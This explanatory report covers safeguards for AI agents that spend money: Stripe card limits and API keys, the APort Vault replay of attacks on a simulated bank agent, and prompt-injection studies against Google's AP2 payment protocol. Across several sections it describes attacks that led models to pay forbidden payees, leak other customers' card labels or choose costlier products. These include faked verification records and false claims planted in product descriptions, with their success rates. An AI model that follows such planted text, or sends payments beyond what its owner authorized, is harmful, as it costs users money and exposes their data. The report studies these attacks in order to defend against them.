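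By default, Bridge, whose cards draw on stablecoins, does not let businesses approve individual charges, because a blockchain transaction takes too long. In rare cases, Stripe declines a charge but cannot get its answer to the card network, and the network approves it. Stripe sets no money aside for such a charge, but the merchant may still collect payment.

### Charges that grow or arrive without approval

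In Stripe's example of an overcharge, a business approves a charge of 75 dollars and the merchant captures 92 dollars, perhaps because a restaurant added a tip or a supplier made a mistake. Stripe explains that the capture goes through because neither the spending limits nor the card's status applies at that stage. If Acme's 99-dollar charge grew by the same proportion, the shop would collect about 121 dollars from a card with a 100-dollar limit.

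The business can dispute the extra 17 dollars within 110 days after the transaction clears. Stripe suggests having an agent compare the two amounts and file the dispute automatically. This may recover the money but does not prevent the loss. An owner who wants to risk no more than 100 dollars on a purchase would need a lower cap, such as 80 dollars, to leave room for an overcharge like the one in Stripe's example.

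Merchants can also take money without first requesting approval, which Stripe calls a force post. The usual reason is an offline terminal, such as one used to sell food on an aircraft without internet, according to *Card transactions*, sampoder's developer guide for the card program HCB. HCB cannot block these charges, only dispute them afterwards, and they have pushed some of its customers' balances below zero. A small balance is therefore a less reliable limit on a card than in a crypto wallet.

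Single-use cards have the same weakness. In one of Stripe's scenarios, Stripe cancels a card after a 15-dollar payment, and a merchant then takes another 5 dollars by force post. The network's rules require Stripe to pay, and the business may have to file a dispute.

Stripe permits recurring charges on expired cards, so a forgotten subscription that an agent started can continue after the card's expiry date. The owner has to cancel the card to stop the charges.

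### The key that creates the cards

All these limits work only if the agent cannot change them. A business creates cards and sets their limits by sending commands to Stripe with an API key, a secret code that identifies its software. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* warns that anyone with an account's full secret key can do anything in the account, including sending money out of it. For agents, Stripe recommends restricted keys, which a business can set to allow no access, read access or write access to each type of record.

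Suppose the school's agent held a key with write access to cards. An attacker who tricked the agent could have it raise the 100-dollar limit to as much as 10,000 dollars, Stripe's default maximum for a single authorization. The agent could also create 20 more cards, each with the default limit of 500 dollars a day, and spend 10,000 dollars a day on them if the balance allowed it. A limit on the cardholder would cover all 20 cards, but the attacker could get around that too if the key also allowed the agent to create cardholders.

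A business whose Stripe account has extra access can ask an agent to create cardholders and cards. Stripe's documentation shows that the general list of commands in its connection for AI tools covers only reading card records.

When a business marks a key as belonging to an agent, Stripe's approval rules apply to it automatically, according to Stripe's *API keys*. By default, a person has to approve the agent's refunds, payouts and outgoing payments. But Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* doesn't list creating a card or raising its limit among the actions that a business can put under these rules. An attacker who controls the agent might therefore be able to create a card without approval, even though a payout would require it. A business that lets an agent create cards should test whether any other confirmation applies.

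A small program can hold the key instead of the spending agent. The program looks up the supplier and the price in the school's purchasing system, creates a card with matching limits and gives the agent only the card details. If a prompt injection makes the agent ask for a 5,000-dollar card for a 99-dollar order, the program still limits the card to 99 dollars because it takes the amount from the order.

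Stripe suggests that an agent watching for fraud could freeze a card after a suspicious charge. This raises the same difficulty, because freezing a card and raising its limit both change the card's record, and a key with write access appears to permit either. It would be safer for the agent to send its request to a program that can only freeze cards.

### Who creates an agent's card

Stripe's competitors include Ramp, Mercury, Corpay and Sunrate, which PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026) named in November among the companies giving agents corporate cards. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that JPMorgan now blocks agents from shopping with its customers' ordinary credit cards. This may increase demand for cards issued to agents.

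Companies differ on who creates the card. Corpay's product, launched in July, lets approved agents create virtual cards within the company's payment controls (Bacudo, 2026, *Corpay launches Agent Card for AI business payments*). At Ramp, an agent can request a card, and the issuer checks the request against the company's policies. Mercury requires a person to issue each agent card (FinTech Global, *Mercury puts AI agents on the company spending line*).

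After that, agents with Mercury cards can buy without approval for each purchase. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026) reports that the company controls the budget, merchants and categories, and that the agent cannot raise its own limit. Mercury does not build the agents, according to its *Agent cards*, so these limits have to work with any model the customer uses.

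If only a person can create cards, a tricked agent cannot increase its spending power by issuing itself more. But the customer removes this protection by giving the agent a key that can create cards. Mercury's API can also issue virtual cards and manage their spending limits, according to its *Issue and manage cards via API*. Letting agents create cards is more convenient for a company that makes hundreds of small purchases, but the company then needs a limit on total spending across all the cards.

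### One purchase or a monthly budget

Link, Stripe's consumer wallet, has one of the stricter designs. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* follows an agent buying a $35 book from Stripe Press. The agent submits a request with the seller and the amount, and the customer has 30 minutes to approve it on Link's website or app. Link then supplies a single-use card number, which stays valid for 12 hours in Stripe's sample. If shipping raises the price, the agent has to request approval again before it can pay the higher amount.

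The customer's real card number never reaches the agent. Stripe also recommends saving the temporary number in a file instead of showing it to the model, because conversation logs might keep it.

The approval screen has a weakness similar to the one Citibank's staff faced, because the customer relies on a purchase description, at least 100 characters long, that the agent wrote. For a virtual card, the agent also supplies the merchant's name and web address. With a Shared Payment Token, Link itself identifies the seller, so the customer has more reliable information about the seller.

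One-purchase cards can also fail during honest purchases. Some merchants split a bill into several charges or run a small test charge first, and Spendesk's *Lifespan and FAQ of our single use cards* recommends a slightly higher budget to cover the test. Hotels may add charges during a stay. PEX's *Single use vendor cards are automatic* suggests a small buffer for such cases, though a buffer also lets a dishonest merchant take more. For monthly bills, PEX recommends a card with recurring funding.

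A budget card avoids most of this trouble but puts more money at risk. Suppose an agent makes 20 purchases of 40 dollars each month. A thief who steals an unused one-purchase card number can get one authorization of 40 dollars. If the card instead allows 1,000 dollars a month, the thief could take that much, or 2,000 dollars by using it just before and after the limit resets at the end of the month. If a person has to approve every purchase, 20 requests a month are manageable, but 400 could lead to the same inattention as a long queue of invoices.

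The school could use both. A 30-dollar monthly subscription to teaching software could have its own card, locked to the provider and capped at 35 dollars a month to allow for tax. Each piece of equipment would have a single-use card limited to the price in the order, and a teacher would have to approve the first purchase from any new shop. If someone stole the subscription card, the school could cancel it without interrupting the keyboard order.

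## Fixed rules between the agent and the bank: the APort Vault test

A bank transfer has no card issuer to check the merchant, but a company can put its own program between the agent and the bank to refuse any transfer request that breaks a fixed rule. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) measured what such a check adds by replaying 4,371 attacks from a public contest on 14 models, with and without the check. Uchibeke designed, ran and analysed the test, and also founded APort Technologies, which develops the check.

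### How the check decides

The check implements the Open Agent Passport, a public specification. An agent's passport is a signed list of its permissions, such as payments of up to $5,000 each and $25,000 a day. When the model requests a tool call, the agent's software pauses and passes the call to the check.

According to *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026), the check first confirms that the passport is active and covers this kind of action. It then compares the payee, the amount and other fields of the call with the passport's limits. The check refuses the call if it finds any mismatch, if it finds no rules for the action, or if the service that holds the rules is down.

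No language model takes part in the check, so the same call and passport always produce the same decision. The check doesn't use the conversation either, so a persuasive story has no effect on it. In 1,000 timed requests, the median decision took 53 milliseconds, excluding network time.

The check protects only the payments that pass through it. A thief who copies the bank credential could bypass it, and so could an agent with another payment tool. It would be safer for the checking program to hold the credential itself, like the small program that holds a business's Stripe key.

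### The contest and its five levels

From March to August 2026, contestants competed for prizes totalling $6,500 by trying to persuade a chat agent at a simulated bank to make forbidden transfers. Uchibeke removed empty messages and a few that contained personal information, which left 4,371 attacks from 1,128 sessions. Almost all the attacks date from one week in March. Contestants most often claimed some form of authority or simply asked for the money.

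Each attack belongs to one of five levels, which differ in what the agent's passport allows.

| Level | Permitted payees | Largest payment | Further conditions | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone | $50,000 | None listed | 709 |
| 2 | Three listed payees | $2,500 | None listed | 938 |
| 3 | One listed payee | $500 | Daily cap | 578 |
| 4 | One listed payee | $1,000 | Daily cap, audit code, safeguard against duplicates | 1,293 |
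| 5 | Nobody | No payments | None needed | 853 |

Levels 2 to 4 are the real test, because there the agent is allowed to pay only some people. At Level 1 no transfer breaks a rule about payees, and at Level 5 every transfer is forbidden.

Uchibeke's earlier paper on the contest compared the two extremes. Contestants succeeded in 74.6% of attempts at Level 1 and in none of 879 attempts at Level 5, where a $5,000 prize went unclaimed. These results are weak evidence about resistance to attack. The check let almost every Level 1 transfer through because the passport permitted it, and the Level 5 passport would have blocked an honest payment too. The later replay is a much better experiment because it runs the same attacks on the same models and changes only whether the check is present.

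### The replay

Uchibeke ran each attack in two forms, one with only the contestant's final message and one with the whole series of messages that led up to it. The models came from eight companies and included Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some runs did not finish, so the two groups differ in size. The results for Levels 2 to 4 were as follows.

| Outcome at Levels 2 to 4 | Without the check | With the check |
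|---|---|---|
| All runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Runs with a payment request | 28,543 | 25,527 |
| Runs with a completed payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Runs that paid a forbidden payee | 140 | 0 |

The difference remains when the comparison covers only the 68,970 cases that finished under both conditions. In those, the models paid a forbidden payee 105 times without the check and never with it. They requested payments about equally often either way, so the check worked by stopping forbidden transfers after the models had requested them, not by making the models more cautious.

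A check that refused every transfer would also have scored zero, but this one allowed 25,453 of the 25,640 transfer calls it received at these levels. It refused 187: 148 for a forbidden payee, 17 for an invalid amount, 13 for exceeding a limit and 9 for a missing audit code. All these calls followed an attack, so the figures don't show how often the check would block legitimate payments.

The outcomes come from the simulated bank's record of transfers. Two AI models also judged the transcripts, and one missed 35.6% of the transfers that the record confirmed. This is another reason to have software decide whether a payment fits the rules, rather than a model that reads the conversation.

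### Why zero observed is not zero risk

A finite test with no failures still leaves room for a small failure rate. Suppose a share r of attackers could get a forbidden payment past the check. The runs at Levels 2 to 4 draw on 790 sessions, and the chance that every one of them would fail is

(1 − r)^790

If r is 0.38%, this chance is about 5%. A larger r would make a result of zero less likely, so 0.38% is the upper bound at the 95% confidence level. Without the check, 24 of the 790 sessions, or 3.0%, led to at least one forbidden payment.

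Counting each run as an independent trial would give a much smaller bound, 0.0043%. Uchibeke rightly prefers the larger figure, because messages from the same contestant resemble each other and the same message went to many models.

The bound applies to attackers like these contestants, who typed their messages directly to the agent. It doesn't cover criminals with more time and money, or attacks on the software that runs the check.

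Zero was also the expected result whatever the contestants wrote, because the benchmark counts a payment as forbidden if the payee is not on the list, and the check refuses any such payee. If the code is correct and every transfer passes through it, no message to the model can produce a failure. Uchibeke concedes this about Level 5, where the passport forbids everything, but it is also largely true of the payee rule at Levels 2 to 4. The zero is good evidence that the code worked on thousands of awkward requests, but it cannot reveal a wrong entry in the list, because the same list defines the correct answer.

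The test used a local copy of APort's software, which matched the company's online service on all 100 cases compared. At Level 4 the copy also required an audit code that the published rules do not enforce, so the result at that level applies only to the stricter version. Uchibeke has a conflict of interest but has released the data and analysis code, so others can recompute the main figures.

### How the models did without the check

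Without any check, the models paid a forbidden payee in only 0.18% of runs at Levels 2 to 4. Two sessions produced half of these 140 payments, and one of those sessions produced 67. The total therefore reflects a few ideas that worked repeatedly.

The most successful type of attack faked a record showing that the bank's verification tool had already approved the payee. These attacks came from eight sessions, all at Level 2, and led to 111 forbidden payments across seven models when Uchibeke replayed the full conversations. The models treated the payee as already verified. None of these attacks got past the check, which looked up the actual payee in the passport.

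A company still has reason to keep the check even if it uses one of the five models, out of 14, that never paid a forbidden payee. Changing models could well stop a known attack, since no single attack worked on more than five models. But the test covered a limited set of attacks, and a new version of a model may behave differently. An attacker can also easily try many times, so even a rate of one in 550 is a poor guarantee for an account with real money in it.

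At Level 4 of the benchmark, 79.4% of runs without the check contained a payment request, but nearly all the requests named the one approved address. The agent's instructions told it to make documented transfers to that address, and its transaction history showed earlier payments there. Only 25 of the 34,972 runs at this level paid anyone else.

Those permitted payments may still have been improper. They followed messages from people trying to extract money, and the check established only that the payee, amount and other fields were allowed by the passport. It could not determine whether anybody owed the money.

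At Level 5, the instructions told the agent to call the transfer tool and said that a check would intercept the call. Without the check, money moved in 5,362 of 22,320 runs. A company could recreate this situation by telling its agent to rely on a check and then letting payments through when the check is down. With the check in place, the models made 9,385 transfer requests in 4,960 runs, often retrying after a refusal, and none of the requests succeeded.

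### Checking the tool or checking the call

Many agents run on software frameworks that control what happens when a model makes a tool call. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the toolkit that connects agents to Stripe. A capability gate controls which tools an agent may use. Authorizing each call also requires checking its values, such as the amount and the account number.

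All three frameworks could restrict which tools an agent could use, but by default none of them blocked a call whose values broke the owner's rules. An agent with permission to issue refunds could therefore choose the amount and the recipient, which makes it a confused deputy if an attacker influences those choices. The audit covered only public code, so Stripe's own servers may apply further checks.

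To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic used a mock payment system and gave LangChain a tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain executed the call as delivered. ScopeGate, a checking program that Mellafe Zuvic wrote, refused the same call because the new account was not on the owner's list.

ScopeGate allows a call only if the tool is on the list, restricted values such as the account are approved, the amount is a real number below the ceiling, and the request carries a unique key where one is required. The key guards against paying the same request twice. If any error occurs, ScopeGate refuses the call.

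| Test of ScopeGate | Result |
|---|---|
| 48 prepared calls designed to slip past the rules | None allowed |
| 29 unauthorized calls from an AI attacker that learned the reason for each refusal | None allowed |
| 10 unauthorized payouts requested by a payment agent running Latam-GPT | All 10 refused |
| 10 harmless calls | None refused |

The numbers are small enough that if ScopeGate wrongly refused a quarter of honest payments, it would still have about a 6% chance of approving ten in a row. The prepared calls did expose a fault in an earlier version. That version refused an amount only if it was greater than the ceiling, and the special value that computers use for "not a number" is never greater than anything. A call with that value as its amount passed, and because the rules are fixed, the same mistake would recur every time.

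The same paper reports much higher failure rates for unprotected models than the APort replay does. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted an unauthorized action in 60.3% of tests, and the 15 flagship models in 18.9%. The tests included some older models and some actions other than payments. The attacks also differed from APort's, because they presented the harmful action as a necessary step in the user's task. This disguise raised mistral-large's rate of attempts from 2.7% of tests to 45.9%. APort's contestants mostly claimed authority or asked outright, so its low failure rates may not hold for an agent that reads an invoice containing a well-disguised attack.

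### Working out the permitted payee from the task

An allowlist works for regular suppliers, but an agent may need to pay somebody new. In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) tried deriving the limits from each request. If a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a particular file, a language model given only trusted material turns the request into rules. Ordinary code then checks that the payee came from that file and not from another message.

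To test how much checking a call's contents helps, Li and colleagues removed that check from the system. On one set of attacks against the model Llama 3.3 70B, the attackers' success rate rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. The system could still block calls to the wrong tool, but an attacker could use an allowed tool with the wrong details.

Li and colleagues also tested increasingly narrow permissions on simulated banking tasks. A permission that named only the tool let through 89.29% of unauthorized requests. This fell to 5.95% when the permission also limited where the values came from, at what stage of the task the agent could act and how many times. The size of the drop depends partly on the test, since they had added requests that came at the wrong stage or repeated a used permission. The system accepted every legitimate request.

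All the remaining failures came from one task, in which the user's own request identified the attacker's account as a new landlord's. The system correctly traced the account to the user, but the user was wrong. A company would face the same problem if an employee believed a fraudulent email about Northgate's bank details and asked the agent to pay the new account, so someone still has to call the supplier to check the details.

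### Writing the rules correctly

Uchibeke's test began with correct rules, but companies have to write their own. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of research on controls for coding agents, finds that studies of enforcement assume the rules are correct and do not measure mistakes in writing them.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has offered a similar check for agents since March (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). One sample rule in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* permits refunds only if the user is John and the amount is below $500. An owner can describe a rule in plain English, and the service converts it into code.

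Such a conversion can lose a condition. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested rules that language models had written directly from descriptions. The ownership condition was missing from 60% of the rules that needed it, and the condition on a record's status was missing from 44% of the rules that needed that one. A rule letting managers pay their own team's invoices could become one that lets them pay any team's, and the code would enforce the wrong rule without producing an error. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, its service checks for overly permissive rules before they take effect. The owner should also test some payments that should fail, such as one dollar to an unlisted payee.

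### Totals across several payments

Checking each call separately can miss a problem with the total. Uchibeke acknowledges in the earlier paper that an attacker could split a large sum into several permitted transfers. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes more generally how a series of permitted calls can still break a policy that covers the whole series.

Keeping a running total helps, but simultaneous payments can still exceed the limit, as with the school's Stripe card. In *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, Peng and Wu (2026) tested 256 simultaneous transfers against a budget that covered 50, and ordinary checks let through about 80. When the software treated the check and the payment as a single step, exactly 50 went through.

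A spending cap can also fail if it counts only completed transfers. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes three 2,000-dollar transfers requested at the same time under a 5,000-dollar cap. Because none has completed when the rule is checked, all three are allowed. Counting requests instead would block the third.

Human approval lengthens the gap between the budget check and the payment. While a 400-dollar invoice waits for a manager, another agent may spend the last of the budget. Checking again after the manager agrees prevents overspending, but the company then has to refuse an invoice it has just approved. Peng and Wu found that reserving the money when the request enters the queue avoids both problems.

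A running total must also cover all of the agent's activity. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that such policies count events only within one session, and that the calling software supplies the session's identifier. If an agent can start new sessions, it gets a new allowance each time, so a cap of 500 dollars per session would permit 5,000 dollars over ten sessions. A daily cap has to apply to the account the money comes from, whichever session or agent makes the request.

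## Signed spending limits: Google's Agent Payments Protocol

A company can enforce its payment rules on its own server, but a shopper's agent deals with stores, wallets and card processors that don't have the shopper's rules. Under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, the user signs a record, called a mandate, of what the agent may buy and how much it may pay. Each company checks the purchase against the mandate before taking part.

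Version 0.2, released on April 28, 2026, is still the latest published specification. Its main addition was payment while the user is away. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* gives the example of an agent that buys limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale. Google also donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes open standards, where two working groups now continue the work.

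### The five roles

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles. The shopping agent finds products, assembles the order and makes the purchase. The merchant supplies the goods and the price. The credential provider, often a digital wallet, holds the user's payment methods and releases one for the purchase. The merchant's payment processor collects the money. The trusted surface is the screen where the user reads and approves a mandate. A wallet app, a browser or a phone's operating system could provide it.

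A language model may play any role except the trusted surface, which must run on ordinary code. Otherwise a tricked model could show the user a $200 limit and have them sign a $2,000 one. Every company must also check mandates with ordinary code, even a merchant whose sales agent is a language model.

One company may take on several roles, or all five. The maker of a shopping agent could also supply the trusted screen and store the user's cards. The separation between the roles would then depend entirely on how well the company built its software.

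The user's signature can come from a wallet, using a credential that an outside issuer vouches for, or from the company behind the agent, which signs once the user has approved the mandate on its screen. In the second case, merchants have to trust that company. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the company to keep its signing key where the agent can't use it, because an agent with access to the key could sign its own mandate for any amount.

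### Open and closed mandates

The merchant checks the Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent buys. The credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network check the Payment Mandate, which covers the payment. Because the two mandates are separate, a wallet can approve a payment without seeing what the user is buying.

Either mandate can be open or closed. A closed mandate authorizes one specific order or payment for an exact amount. An open mandate sets limits within which the agent can later create a closed one. If the user is present, they see the final order and sign the closed mandates themselves. Otherwise, they sign open mandates in advance, and the agent signs the closed ones when it finds something to buy.

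Earlier descriptions of AP2 and both studies that have attacked it use the names Intent Mandate, Cart Mandate and Payment Mandate. The Intent Mandate records the user's request and the Cart Mandate records the final order, so they correspond roughly to the open and closed Checkout Mandates.

### Two tickets for at most 200 dollars

Suppose a user asks an agent on Monday to buy two concert tickets before Friday for no more than 200 dollars in total. The tickets go on sale on Wednesday. The user would accept rear seats at 60 dollars each or balcony seats at 90. The agent turns the request into two open mandates with the following limits.

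| Limit | Value | Mandate | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Two tickets, rear or balcony | Checkout | The merchant |
| Merchant | The venue's box office | Checkout | The merchant |
| Payee | The venue's box office | Payment | The credential provider |
| Amount | At most 20,000 cents | Payment | The credential provider |
| Payment date | No later than Thursday | Payment | The credential provider |
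| Matching order | An order made under this Checkout Mandate | Payment | The payment processor |

The trusted surface displays the limits, and the user approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint. The user's key then signs both mandates. Each one specifies the agent's public key, so a thief who copied the mandates could not use them without the matching private key.

Both mandates also carry an expiry time, which AP2 recommends setting as early as the task allows. An expiry at midnight on Thursday stops the agent from using the mandates on Friday, but only the limit on the payment date stops it from signing on Thursday for a payment the following week.

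On Wednesday the purchase goes through in five steps.

1. The agent puts two rear seats in its cart. With a 15-dollar fee, the total is 135 dollars. The box office sends back the order with its own digital signature.
2. The agent signs a closed Checkout Mandate for that order and a closed Payment Mandate for 135 dollars from the user's card to the box office.
3. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider. The provider checks the signatures and compares the payment with the user's limits. If everything matches, it releases a payment token for this purchase.
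4. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandates to the box office, which checks that the order is the one it signed and that the tickets fit the user's list.
5. The box office passes the token to its payment processor, which confirms that the payment belongs to this order and collects the money. The processor and the box office each return a signed receipt.

If the order came to 210 dollars, the credential provider would refuse it in step 3, so the box office would never receive a token. If the cart held three tickets, the box office should refuse the order in step 4.

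The closed Payment Mandate contains a hash of the order that the box office signed. This ties the payment to the order, much as a digest can tie a person's approval to a draft payment. If someone replaces a ticket with a T-shirt, the order's hash changes and the payment no longer matches it. A Stripe Shared Payment Token is less restrictive because it fixes the seller and the maximum amount but not the order. Each closed mandate also contains a hash of the open mandate it is based on, so nobody can pair the order with looser limits that the user signed for another task.

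Some requests are hard to express as limits. AP2's documentation mentions a user who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can check the price, but it can check "close to the main stage" only if someone lists the acceptable seats. A merchant unsure whether it can meet a request can require the user to come back and confirm. The item limit also applies to a single order, so the agent could not buy one ticket now and the second an hour later under the same mandate.

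The documentation is inconsistent about units. It defines the amount limit in cents, and 200 dollars appears as 20000 in its sample mandate, but the short example beside the definition uses 100.50. A separate limit on total spending has the example value 1000.00, which looks like dollars. A developer who entered 20000 there, meaning 200 dollars, might authorize 20,000 dollars. The trusted surface should convert the value the same way as the software that will enforce it, so that the user can notice the extra zeros.

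### Who counts the payments

The 200-dollar limit in the example applies to each payment. After buying the first pair of tickets, a tricked agent might try to use the same open mandates for a second pair. AP2 forbids an agent to present the mandates again unless it has received a signed rejection of the previous attempt. The documentation suggests enforcing this rule with ordinary code that checks each closed mandate before signing it with the agent's key.

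That safeguard is part of the shopping agent's own software. The credential provider, the card network and the payment processor may also reject repeated use of a mandate, but AP2 does not require them to. If the agent's software failed and none of them rejected the repeated use, the agent could sign five orders of 135 dollars each, spending 675 dollars for a user who had agreed to 200.

The credential provider is well placed to prevent this because it sees each Payment Mandate before it releases a token. It could accept an open mandate for one successful purchase and then cancel the mandate. For repeat purchases, such as a monthly delivery, AP2 offers a budget limit, and whoever checks it must add up earlier payments. AP2 also lets the user limit how often the agent may buy and how many times in total.

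### Treating the agent as an attacker

AP2's security notes describe preventing prompt injection as infeasible and tell developers to treat every language model and agent as a potential attacker. According to AP2, enforcing the user's limits should keep the worst-case damage "strictly bounded". This applies least privilege to a purchase. An agent compromised by prompt injection might choose a bad seat, but the credential provider would still refuse to pay a stranger or to pay the box office more than 200 dollars.

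The limits on items are weaker than the limits on money because the merchant checks the items, and a dishonest merchant gains by skipping the check. The credential provider cannot check them instead, because it does not see the order. A merchant on the user's list could therefore take payment for the wrong tickets, and the signed records would help only afterwards, when the user disputed the charge. So a short list of trusted merchants protects the user better than a long one.

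### Planted text in a shoe shop

The earlier of the two attack studies was small. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping system on AP2 with four agents, all running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The user was present and always asked for basketball shoes to wear outdoors. The researchers ran each of three conditions ten times.

With honest product descriptions, the system ranked suitable shoes first. When a merchant's description contained an injection, that merchant's product came first in all ten trials. In six trials, the ranking clearly contradicted the user's wishes, for example about the brand. In the other four, the product partly fitted the request, so the injection's effect is less clear.

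In the third condition, a dishonest user tried to obtain other customers' data. The system exposed another customer's data in two trials and made a partial attempt in three more.

With so few trials, the rates are rough. Two leaks in ten trials are compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 51%. The ranking result also does not show a completed purchase, because a user who is present still has to approve the order. Debi and colleagues recommend filtering outside text before the model reads it and having separate software check each request for sensitive data.

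### Three attacks on the sample agents

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) reports a larger test on AP2's own sample code, using 51 fictional customers. In this test, the user is honest and the attacker is a merchant who can write anything in a product description. The researchers tested three kinds of attack.

| Attack | What the planted text changed | Success rate | Model |
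|---|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | Whose payment methods the agent looked up | 90% of 50 scenarios | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Branded Whisper | The items, price or payee in the signed order | 56% of 50 scenarios | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Selection Whisper | Which of the displayed products the agent chose | 73.3% of 90 scenarios | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |

AP2's samples use Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by default, but the 73.3% figure comes from that model's successor. Selection Whisper succeeded in only 23.3% of scenarios on the default model, so the newer model was easier to mislead.

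The researchers improved the first two attacks over three rounds, changing only the wording. Vault Whisper's success rate rose from 32% to 60% and then to 90%, and Branded Whisper's from 14% to 34% and then to 56%. The final figures therefore apply to a merchant who can practise against the sample agent first.

Vault Whisper and Branded Whisper give the agent instructions. Selection Whisper instead makes a false claim, for instance about whether a cheaper product is still available, and the agent's own reasoning leads it to the more expensive one. A model that has learned to ignore instructions in product descriptions may still believe a false statement there. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed planted instructions to promote a product in 7 of 90 scenarios, but acted on a false claim in 9 of 32. The two sets of scenarios differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

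Selection Whisper worked on all 17 Google models tested, at rates from 23.3% to 73.3%. It also worked in 41.1% of runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 1.2% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 5 usually treated the claim as something to check with the merchant, proposed another product or declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand. A model can therefore learn to resist this attack, but more powerful models were not reliably better at it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is larger than the Flash-Lite models, chose the more expensive product in 61.9% of runs.

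Louck and colleagues also tried the attack on Google's consumer assistant. When the user pasted the most effective false claim into the chat, the assistant ignored it in all eight trials. When the assistant found the same claim on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials, compared with none of 12 when the page lacked the claim. The assistant seems to be protected against false claims that users type but not against those on web pages, where a dishonest merchant would put them.

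### Why valid signatures did not help

A digital signature shows who signed a document and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the signer was misled. In these attacks, the planted text influenced the agent before anyone signed.

Vault Whisper did not involve a mandate, because the agent looks up the user's payment methods before there is an order to compare with the user's limits. The sample credential provider returned the payment methods for whichever email address the agent gave it. The agent therefore used its access to the wallet on a stranger's behalf, much as Hardy's compiler used its access to the billing file. AP2 makes the credential provider responsible for confirming that the agent may use a payment method, but the sample did not enforce this at the lookup. The leaked data were labels such as "Mastercard ending in 4242", which reveal that a customer has a certain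 card but are not enough to charge it.

Branded Whisper altered the order before it was signed, so the signature covered the altered version. AP2's limits might have caught some of these changes, but the agent that Louck and colleagues tested leaves the list of limits empty, and AP2's software reports no violation when that list is empty. The agent is one of two sample shopping agents that come with version 0.2, and it handles purchases with the user present. The other sample, for purchases without the user present, fills in a list of payees and a maximum amount.

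An empty list is defensible if the user reads and approves the exact order, but the user's attention is then the only protection against a wrong price or payee. The study included no human shoppers, so it cannot show how many people would have noticed such an error.

Developers often build on sample code, so the larger danger is that one could adapt this sample for unattended purchases, forget to add limits, and give an agent a properly signed mandate with no maximum amount. AP2 requires software to reject any limit it does not recognize, but the limits are optional, so a missing one causes no error. A credential provider could prevent this by refusing every open Payment Mandate that lacks a maximum amount or a named payee.

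Louck and colleagues applied the other sample's payee list and maximum amount to altered orders from 27 models to see what the limits would have prevented. The planted text in these tests contained false statements instead of instructions.

| Change to the order | Successful attacks | Result with the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to a different merchant | 634 | All refused |
| Higher price | 534 | All refused if the maximum equals the listed price |
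| Unwanted extra item | 597 | None refused |
| More expensive product | 567 | All refused under a tight maximum, but allowed under a generous one |

In the second row, the listed price was 349 dollars and the altered orders came to 401.35, so a maximum of 500 dollars would have let them through. The extra items got past both limits because they did not raise the total above the displayed price. AP2's item limit should refuse them, since an order has to match the user's list exactly, but the merchant who performs that check is the one cheating in this attack.

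The researchers got these results by applying AP2's checking software to orders they had already collected. They did not run Selection Whisper against the working version of the agent with limits.

### A defence that checks the order

Louck and colleagues propose additional checks called A-VIP (AP2 Verified-Intent Protection). They block the first two attacks without using a language model to judge whether a product description is honest.

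To stop Vault Whisper, A-VIP prevents the agent from choosing whose payment methods to look up. The agent sends only its login session number, and the credential provider works out which user it belongs to. The provider returns a token that works once, for one order and one merchant, and expires within five minutes. The researchers used a program to check every possible sequence of events in a small model with three users and three merchants, and it found no way for one user's data to leak to another. The proof assumes that the credential provider is honest and that the cryptography works. The provider could stop this leak more simply by refusing lookups for anyone except the logged-in user. Louck and colleagues reported the flaw to Google, which accepted it as a moderate-severity bug and assigned an engineer, but the sample still had the flaw when they wrote their paper.

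A-VIP counters Branded Whisper by comparing the final order with what the merchant displayed. The shopping software saves each product's identifier, price and currency when the agent sees the listing. A-VIP later refuses any order with an unlisted item, a changed price, a quantity above the user's request or a total that differs from the sum of its lines. It also refuses payment to anyone except the merchant that displayed the product. These checks caught all seven types of altered order in the tests and refused no legitimate ones. Taxes, shipping and discounts are allowed as separate lines if the merchant displayed them or the user authorized them. The comparison is reliable only if ordinary code saves the listing, because a prompt-injected model could save a false copy.

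A-VIP's checks cannot detect Selection Whisper because the order contains a real product at its displayed price. They accepted all 68 orders that resulted from successful attacks. A-VIP can only ask the user to confirm the order, which it does when the user has not given a budget and the order costs more than the cheapest product that meets the request. This rule flagged all 68 orders.

The same rule interrupts people who want the more expensive product. In 24 honest requests of this kind, it triggered a confirmation request for all 16 that gave no budget and none of the 8 that gave one. If a budget turns off confirmation for an honest purchase, it also turns it off for a dishonest upgrade that costs less than the budget, although Louck and colleagues present a stated budget as a way to remove these interruptions without losing protection.

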